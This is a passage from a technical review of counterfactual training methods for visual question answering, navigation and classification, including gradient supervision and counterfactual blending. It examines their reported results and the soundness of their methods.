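Teney and his co-authors also rate existing methods for these faults, and their table appears to show none of the three in gradient supervision. This fits the ECCV experiments, which used a held-out validation set and tested the same model on both kinds of data. But the rating covers only the procedure. The stronger underlying model was tuned for VQA-CP, and even with a sound procedure, a gain on yes/no questions is not evidence of better reasoning about images.

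Two entries for gradient supervision (GS) in the paper's results are misleading. Its listed accuracy on VQA v2 (46.2% overall) and the breakdown by question type are identical to its results on the focused test, so someone probably copied the wrong columns. Another table lists a gain of 1.4 points on "other" questions, but that figure includes the effect of the edited examples, and the GS loss itself lowered the score by 0.3 points.

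The paper recommends judging methods only on "other" questions and averaging small gains over several training runs with different random seeds. Gradient supervision shows no gain on VQA-CP when judged only on "other" questions, and the ECCV paper reports no averages over several runs for its VQA scores.

The questions that have human attention maps are not a random sample, and their answers are distributed more like those in the VQA-CP test set than like the rest of the training data. In the critique, Teney and his co-authors also raise this as a possible problem for two other methods, but gradient supervision takes its VQA pairs from such maps too. Some of the gain from the edited examples may therefore come from extra training on a favourable subset.

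### A retest in 2026

Erskine and colleagues tested whether counterfactual pairs let a model learn from less data. They compared gradient supervision with the ordinary loss and with their own looser losses, which control only the slope towards the counterfactual. Their text classifier closely follows the one in the ECCV paper, but they weighted the gradient supervision loss and the ordinary loss equally instead of 20 to 1.

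The tests used human-edited versions of the film reviews. For AG News, a set of news articles on four topics, they used versions written by two language models. The table gives test accuracy with 500 training examples. In the columns marked "half", only half of those examples had a counterfactual partner.

| Data | Ordinary loss (%) | GS (%) | GS, half (%) | Softplus (%) | Softplus, half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
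| Film reviews | 75.4 | 75.8 | 53.9 | 67.6 | 66.8 |
| AG News, edits by Llama3-70B | 69.1 | 71.0 | 27.7 | 75.3 | 75.2 |
| AG News, edits by Llama3-8B | 69.1 | 70.3 | 29.8 | 77.8 | 77.3 |

Gradient supervision raised accuracy on film reviews by 0.4 points, or about two of the 488 test reviews. When the researchers let the model select its own training examples, gradient supervision scored slightly lower than the ordinary loss (71.5% against 72.3%). On AG News it gained one to two points but fell well short of the softplus loss. Many of the AG News pairs may not be real counterfactuals, because human judges found that only 64% of the larger model's edits changed the topic, compared with 87% of the smaller model's.

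These scores do not directly contradict the 2020 results. The size of the training set suggests that the Bristol researchers used the edited reviews only to supply directions, not as labelled examples. They also report a single accuracy for film reviews, without separating original from edited ones, so their test cannot show whether gradient supervision reduced shortcut learning. The scores do suggest that the directions alone do little to improve ordinary accuracy.

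Erskine and colleagues also ran four tests on points in a plane, where a computer search can find the nearest counterfactual for each point. Gradient supervision helped on three of them. In the fourth, the model had to separate two concentric circles after seeing six points. With gradient supervision it scored at most 74.7%, compared with 87.8% with the ordinary loss, and took about twice as long to reach its best score. Erskine and colleagues write that counterfactuals sped up learning or improved accuracy in these tests, but gradient supervision did neither on the circles.

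The strangest result is the collapse with half the pairs. Gradient supervision fell to near chance on both text tasks, but the softplus loss was hardly affected. Missing pairs can't be the whole explanation, because only about 7% of the VQA training examples had a partner in 2020 and that model trained normally. One possible cause is a fault in the code. If the program stores a missing direction as a vector of zeros, the slope in the softplus loss is zero, but the cosine in the GS loss involves a division by zero. The formula in the paper would prevent this by leaving examples without a direction out of the average, so the cause remains unknown.

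### Small models and little data

Teney and colleagues acknowledge that their language experiments used simple models and relatively little data, and they leave large language models to future work. The Bristol study did not test large language models either. It used a similar classifier and even fewer examples. *PairCFR* (2024) also uses counterfactual pairs, but it trains a model by comparing examples with one another (contrastive learning) instead of constraining the model's input gradient.

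Gradient supervision may add less to a better model. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton trained a recurrent network on the same film reviews without using the pairing, and it reached 92.0% on edited reviews, slightly more than the 91.2% of the simpler classifier with the GS loss.

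## Counterfactual Vision and Language Learning: altered examples generated by the model

Gradient supervision needs edited examples, and most VQA training questions have none. Abbasnejad and colleagues presented a method at CVPR that generates altered examples without human edits. It blends the embedding of a question or image with that of another training example and searches for the smallest amount of blending that makes the original answer unlikely. It uses the altered example only to weight the original example's loss, and adds no loss on the input gradient.

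### The causal model and the blend

A structural causal model describes how data arise by computing each variable from its causes and an exogenous variable, which is an unobserved input from outside the model. In an ordinary VQA model, one network embeds the question q, another embeds the image v, and a third combines the two embeddings to predict the answer a. Abbasnejad and colleagues add one exogenous variable for the question and one for the image. Changing the question's variable alters the question's embedding but not the image's.

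In practice, each exogenous variable is a blending weight u between 0 and 1. The altered question is

q̃ = u q + (1 − u) q′

where q and q′ stand for embeddings, and q′ comes from a training question chosen at random. With u = 0.7, the result is 70% original and 30% the other question. Images follow the same rule. If u is within a small margin of 1, the method leaves the original unchanged.

The weight starts from a Beta distribution, a distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1. The usual setting, Beta(0.1, 0.1), puts most of the probability near 0 and 1, so a random blend usually lies close to one of the two examples. The method then adds 1 to the first parameter for each correct answer on the training data and 1 to the second for each wrong answer. After 60 correct and 40 wrong answers, the distribution is Beta(60.1, 40.1), with a mean of about 0.6.

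This update is hard to justify. Counting successes and failures is the right way to update a Beta distribution over an unknown success rate, but here the unknown is the original's share of a blend, and 60% accuracy is no evidence that this share should be 0.6. The flaw matters less than it might, because a search then chooses the value of u.

### The search for a small change

Ideally, the search would find the blend closest to the original that changes the model's most likely answer. That is too expensive to compute, so Abbasnejad and colleagues use gradient ascent to maximise

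u² − λ log p(a | q̃, ṽ)

where p(a | q̃, ṽ) is the probability that the model still gives the original answer after the alteration. The first term favours values of u near 1, which barely alter the example. The second grows as the original answer becomes less likely, and λ sets the balance.

Suppose the original answer has a probability of 0.8 at u = 0.9 and 0.2 at u = 0.6. With λ = 1, the objective is 1.03 at u = 0.9 and 1.97 at u = 0.6, so the search selects the larger change. With λ = 0.1, the objective is 0.83 and 0.52, so the search selects the smaller change and the model keeps its answer. The simplified search therefore doesn't guarantee a changed answer. Abbasnejad and colleagues don't report the value of λ they used.

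A blend of two embeddings doesn't necessarily correspond to a real question or image. To illustrate what the altered examples resemble, the researchers looked up the nearest real ones in the VQA v2 test set. For "What color is the person's helmet?", the nearest questions are about the colour of a jacket, which is a sensible alternative. But the researchers describe only some of the questions found this way as reasonable, and a sensible neighbour doesn't make the blend itself meaningful.

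Nobody checks the true answer to a blend either. If the correct answer to both q and q′ is "yes", it may well be "yes" for any blend of them. In that case, a search that lowers the probability of "yes" has found an error in the model rather than a change that matters to the task.

### The reweighted loss

The method computes the ordinary loss on the original example and multiplies it by

ω = min(M, p(a | q, v) / p(a | q̃, ṽ))

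If the original answer has a probability of 0.8 before the alteration and 0.2 after it, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and the example counts four times as much as usual. If the cap M is 3, the weight is 3 instead. The cap prevents a very small denominator from producing a very large weight. Training alternates between steps that use these weights and ordinary steps in which every weight is 1.

Counterfactual Vision and Language Learning gives more weight in training to examples whose answers a small alteration can change. Abbasnejad and colleagues argue that this moves the decision boundary to separate original from altered examples and forces the model to use both the question and the image. But the altered examples have no labels, and the model never has to learn answers to them.

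The paper's banana example shows the difficulty. Suppose a model answers "yellow" whenever it detects a banana, and the training question is "What color is the banana?" Altering the question leaves the probability of "yellow" unchanged, so the weight stays at 1, but altering the image lowers the probability and raises the weight. The model then trains harder on an example that it already answers correctly by using the shortcut.

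Another problem is that the weight depends on the network's parameters, so training may reduce the loss by changing the weight. It can do this by raising the probability of the original answer on the altered input, which teaches the model to ignore the alteration, or by making the model worse on the original input. For example, if the probability after alteration stays at 0.2, lowering the probability on the original from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the weighted loss from 1.15 to 0.23. The ordinary training steps work against this, and treating the weight as a constant avoids both problems.

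### The origin of the weight and the theorem

The weighting comes from methods for learning from logs. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, consider an online advertising log that records which ad a system showed and whether the user clicked, but not whether the user would have clicked a different one. If a new system would choose an ad with probability 0.8 and the old one chose it with probability 0.2, each logged case of that ad should count four times. The weighting works because the old system's probabilities are known.

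In VQA, people supplied the answers, and the model's predictions on altered questions did not influence them, so the ratio does not correct any sampling bias. The weight may still be useful, but only as a rule of thumb.

The same source supplies the theorem that Abbasnejad and colleagues offer in support of their method. With probability at least 1 − γ, and with at least 16 training examples,

R ≤ R̂ + √(18VQ/n) + 15MQ/(n − 1)

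R is the expected loss, R̂ is the average weighted loss on n training examples, and V is the variance of the weighted losses. Q grows with the variety of functions the network can represent and with the confidence required. Both added terms shrink as n grows. The theorem therefore bounds the error from estimating the expected loss on a finite sample. It gives no guarantee for test data from a different distribution, as in VQA-CP.

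The bound also requires a condition that the VQA method appears not to meet. Swaminathan and Joachims scale their losses to lie between −1 and 0, so that capping the weights can only raise the estimated risk. The usual VQA loss is positive, so the cap lowers the estimate and the bound can fail. Swaminathan and Joachims warn that with positive losses a model can get the best possible score by giving zero probability to every recorded output, which is the second problem described above. The proof in Abbasnejad and colleagues' supplement is one sentence that refers to an earlier theorem and doesn't discuss the condition.

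### Results on visual question answering

Abbasnejad and colleagues added the method to BUTD, which Teney and colleagues also used. The strongest competing method they list, adversarial regularisation, penalises a BUTD model when the question alone is enough to predict the answer. The table gives accuracy on VQA-CP.

| Method | All (%) | Yes/no (%) | Number (%) | Other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
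| BUTD | 39.74 | 42.27 | 11.93 | 46.05 |
| Adversarial regularisation | 41.17 | 65.49 | 15.48 | 35.48 |
| Altered images | 41.01 | 44.61 | 12.38 | 46.11 |
| Altered questions | 40.62 | 42.33 | 14.17 | 48.32 |
| Both altered | 42.12 | 45.72 | 12.45 | 48.34 |

The full method scores 2.38 points higher than BUTD and 0.95 points higher than adversarial regularisation. Neither margin is secure, since the table doesn't report variation between training runs. Reproductions of BUTD in other papers differ by about as much, scoring 38.8% in the later critique of VQA-CP by Teney and his co-authors and 37.69% in *Counterfactual VQA* (2021).

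The comparison also omits stronger methods. *Counterfactual VQA* lists two 2019 methods built on BUTD: RUBi, at 44.23%, and Learned-Mixin with an entropy penalty, at 52.01%. CSS, which appeared at the same CVPR and masks important objects and words, scored 58.95%.

The method looks better on "other" questions, the category that Teney and his co-authors later recommended. It gained 2.29 points there, while gradient supervision gained nothing. Of the methods that *Counterfactual VQA* lists, only SSL (50.03%) and Mutant (50.78%) scored higher, and both also generate extra training samples. RUBi scored 39.61%, well below plain BUTD.

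Almost all of this gain comes from altering the questions. Altered images add just 0.06 points on "other" questions and help mainly with yes/no questions. Altered questions also raise the number score by 2.24 points, but most of that gain disappears when the method alters both inputs, and Abbasnejad and colleagues don't explain why.

The gains on "other" questions are larger with less training data:

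| Share of training data | BUTD (%) | With altered examples (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.4 | 33.8 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 33.2 | 40.3 | 7.1 |
| 100% | 46.05 | 48.3 | 2.3 |

They attribute this to the extra information in the altered examples. But many ways of adding variety to training help most when data are scarce, and the VQA experiments include no run with random blends. It is therefore unclear how much the search contributes.

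On the ordinary VQA v2 data, the method raised accuracy from 68.49% to 68.77%. The researchers had expected little improvement, because shortcuts still work on that data. They used a different base model, Pythia, for this test, so the result doesn't show whether the BUTD model trained for VQA-CP would also do well on VQA v2.

### Other tasks

In embodied question answering, a simulated robot walks through a house to answer a question. The experiment measured how close the robot came to its target in 57 unfamiliar environments. Starting 50 steps (about 11 metres) away, it stopped 8.47 metres from the target with altered examples and 8.74 metres without them. From 10 steps away, the distances were 0.67 and 0.74 metres.

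Tests on sentiment analysis and image classification do include random blends. On film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the best model scored 86.4% with ordinary training, 87.1% with random blends and 88.4% with the search. Across the four sentiment models, the search scored between 0.35 and 1.47 points higher than random blending.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 93.02% to 94.2% with random blends and to 94.91% with the search. Two different networks, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, have identical scores in all three columns (95.04%, 95.92% and 96.73%), so someone probably copied one row over the other. The table's caption also calls the accuracies "errors". These are ordinary test sets, so even correct figures would not show that a model had stopped using shortcuts.

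### The navigation sequel

Later in 2020, Parvaneh, Abbasnejad and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Vision-and-Language Navigation*, adapted the method to robots that follow written directions through simulated homes. Their version blends only the visual features along two routes, weighting each feature separately. It searches for weights that make the robot's original actions unlikely while keeping the altered route consistent with the instruction. A second model, trained to write instructions for routes, measures this consistency.

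The loss now includes the altered route directly. The robot must learn to take the original actions in the altered surroundings, and in the main experiments this part of the objective counts five times as much as the original route. Training therefore teaches the robot that the alteration should not affect its actions. Gradient supervision uses counterfactual pairs with different labels, so it teaches a model that the alteration should change its output.

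The table gives the share of routes in unfamiliar homes on which the robot stopped within three metres of its target.

| Training | No blends (%) | Random blends (%) | Searched blends (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human routes | 42.6 | 45.5 | 46.4 |
| With reinforcement learning | 44.9 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
| With generated instructions as well | 50.3 | 52.4 | 53.5 |

Random blends account for most of the improvement, and the search adds about one point each time. On a separate test set, the full method reached 54.9%, compared with 51.5% for Environment Dropout, the method it builds on.

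Parvaneh and colleagues emphasise that, with imitation alone, the gap in success rate between familiar and unfamiliar homes shrank from about 8 points to 2.5. This is partly because success in familiar homes fell from 50.2% to 48.9%.

One NeurIPS reviewer of *Counterfactual Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2020) questioned whether anyone would adopt the full method for such a small gain over random blends. After the researchers replied, the reviewer thought the gain was probably real but still wanted a significance test. Another reviewer asked for evidence that the altered routes changed the robot's decisions, and remained unsure how counterfactual reasoning helped the robot.

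### Generating altered examples since 2020

Generative models can now produce altered images and sentences that people can inspect. In *CF-VLM*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) used the language model Qwen2-72B to write altered captions and the image generator SDXL to make matching pictures. An alteration might turn a red apple green or change "hits the ball" to "misses the ball". They used these examples to fine-tune models that score how well an image matches a caption.

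One loss preserves the ordinary matching of images to captions. Another requires the original caption to match its own image better than the altered image by a set margin. A third requires the original image and caption to match better than the altered image and caption. The third requirement is odd, since the altered caption may describe its image accurately. A model could also satisfy it partly by recognising generated images.

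On ConMe, which tests whether models detect changes to objects, attributes and relations, the CLIP model scored 59.13% with this training and 54.43% with standard fine-tuning. Altering only the captions gave 55.9%, and altering only the images gave 56.1%.

Editing an image can also produce an example with a new answer, which a blended embedding lacks. For *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026), researchers started with multiple-choice questions about images. They prompted a model to pick a wrong option that one local edit could make true, then had Qwen-Image-3.0 make the edit. It succeeded in 4,396 of 5,079 attempts, at a total cost of about 643 yuan.

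In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) run the search during training, as the CVPR method did, but change the input features instead of a blending weight. The search starts from a real example, such as a rejected loan application, and changes its features until the model predicts another class. Training then raises the model's score for real members of that class and lowers it for the generated example. The model also trains on partly changed inputs, which makes it harder to fool with small perturbations.

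The aim is to make the model's explanations realistic, so that a rejected applicant, with the changes the model implies, would resemble someone who repaid a loan. On three of four real tabular datasets, the generated examples came about 10% closer to real members of the target class. On the fourth, the distance did not change significantly.

The method can also discourage reliance on a chosen feature by leaving it out of the comparison between real and generated examples. When Altmeyer and colleagues did this for age, the model's measured sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to zero on one credit dataset but rose from 0.16 to 0.71 on another.
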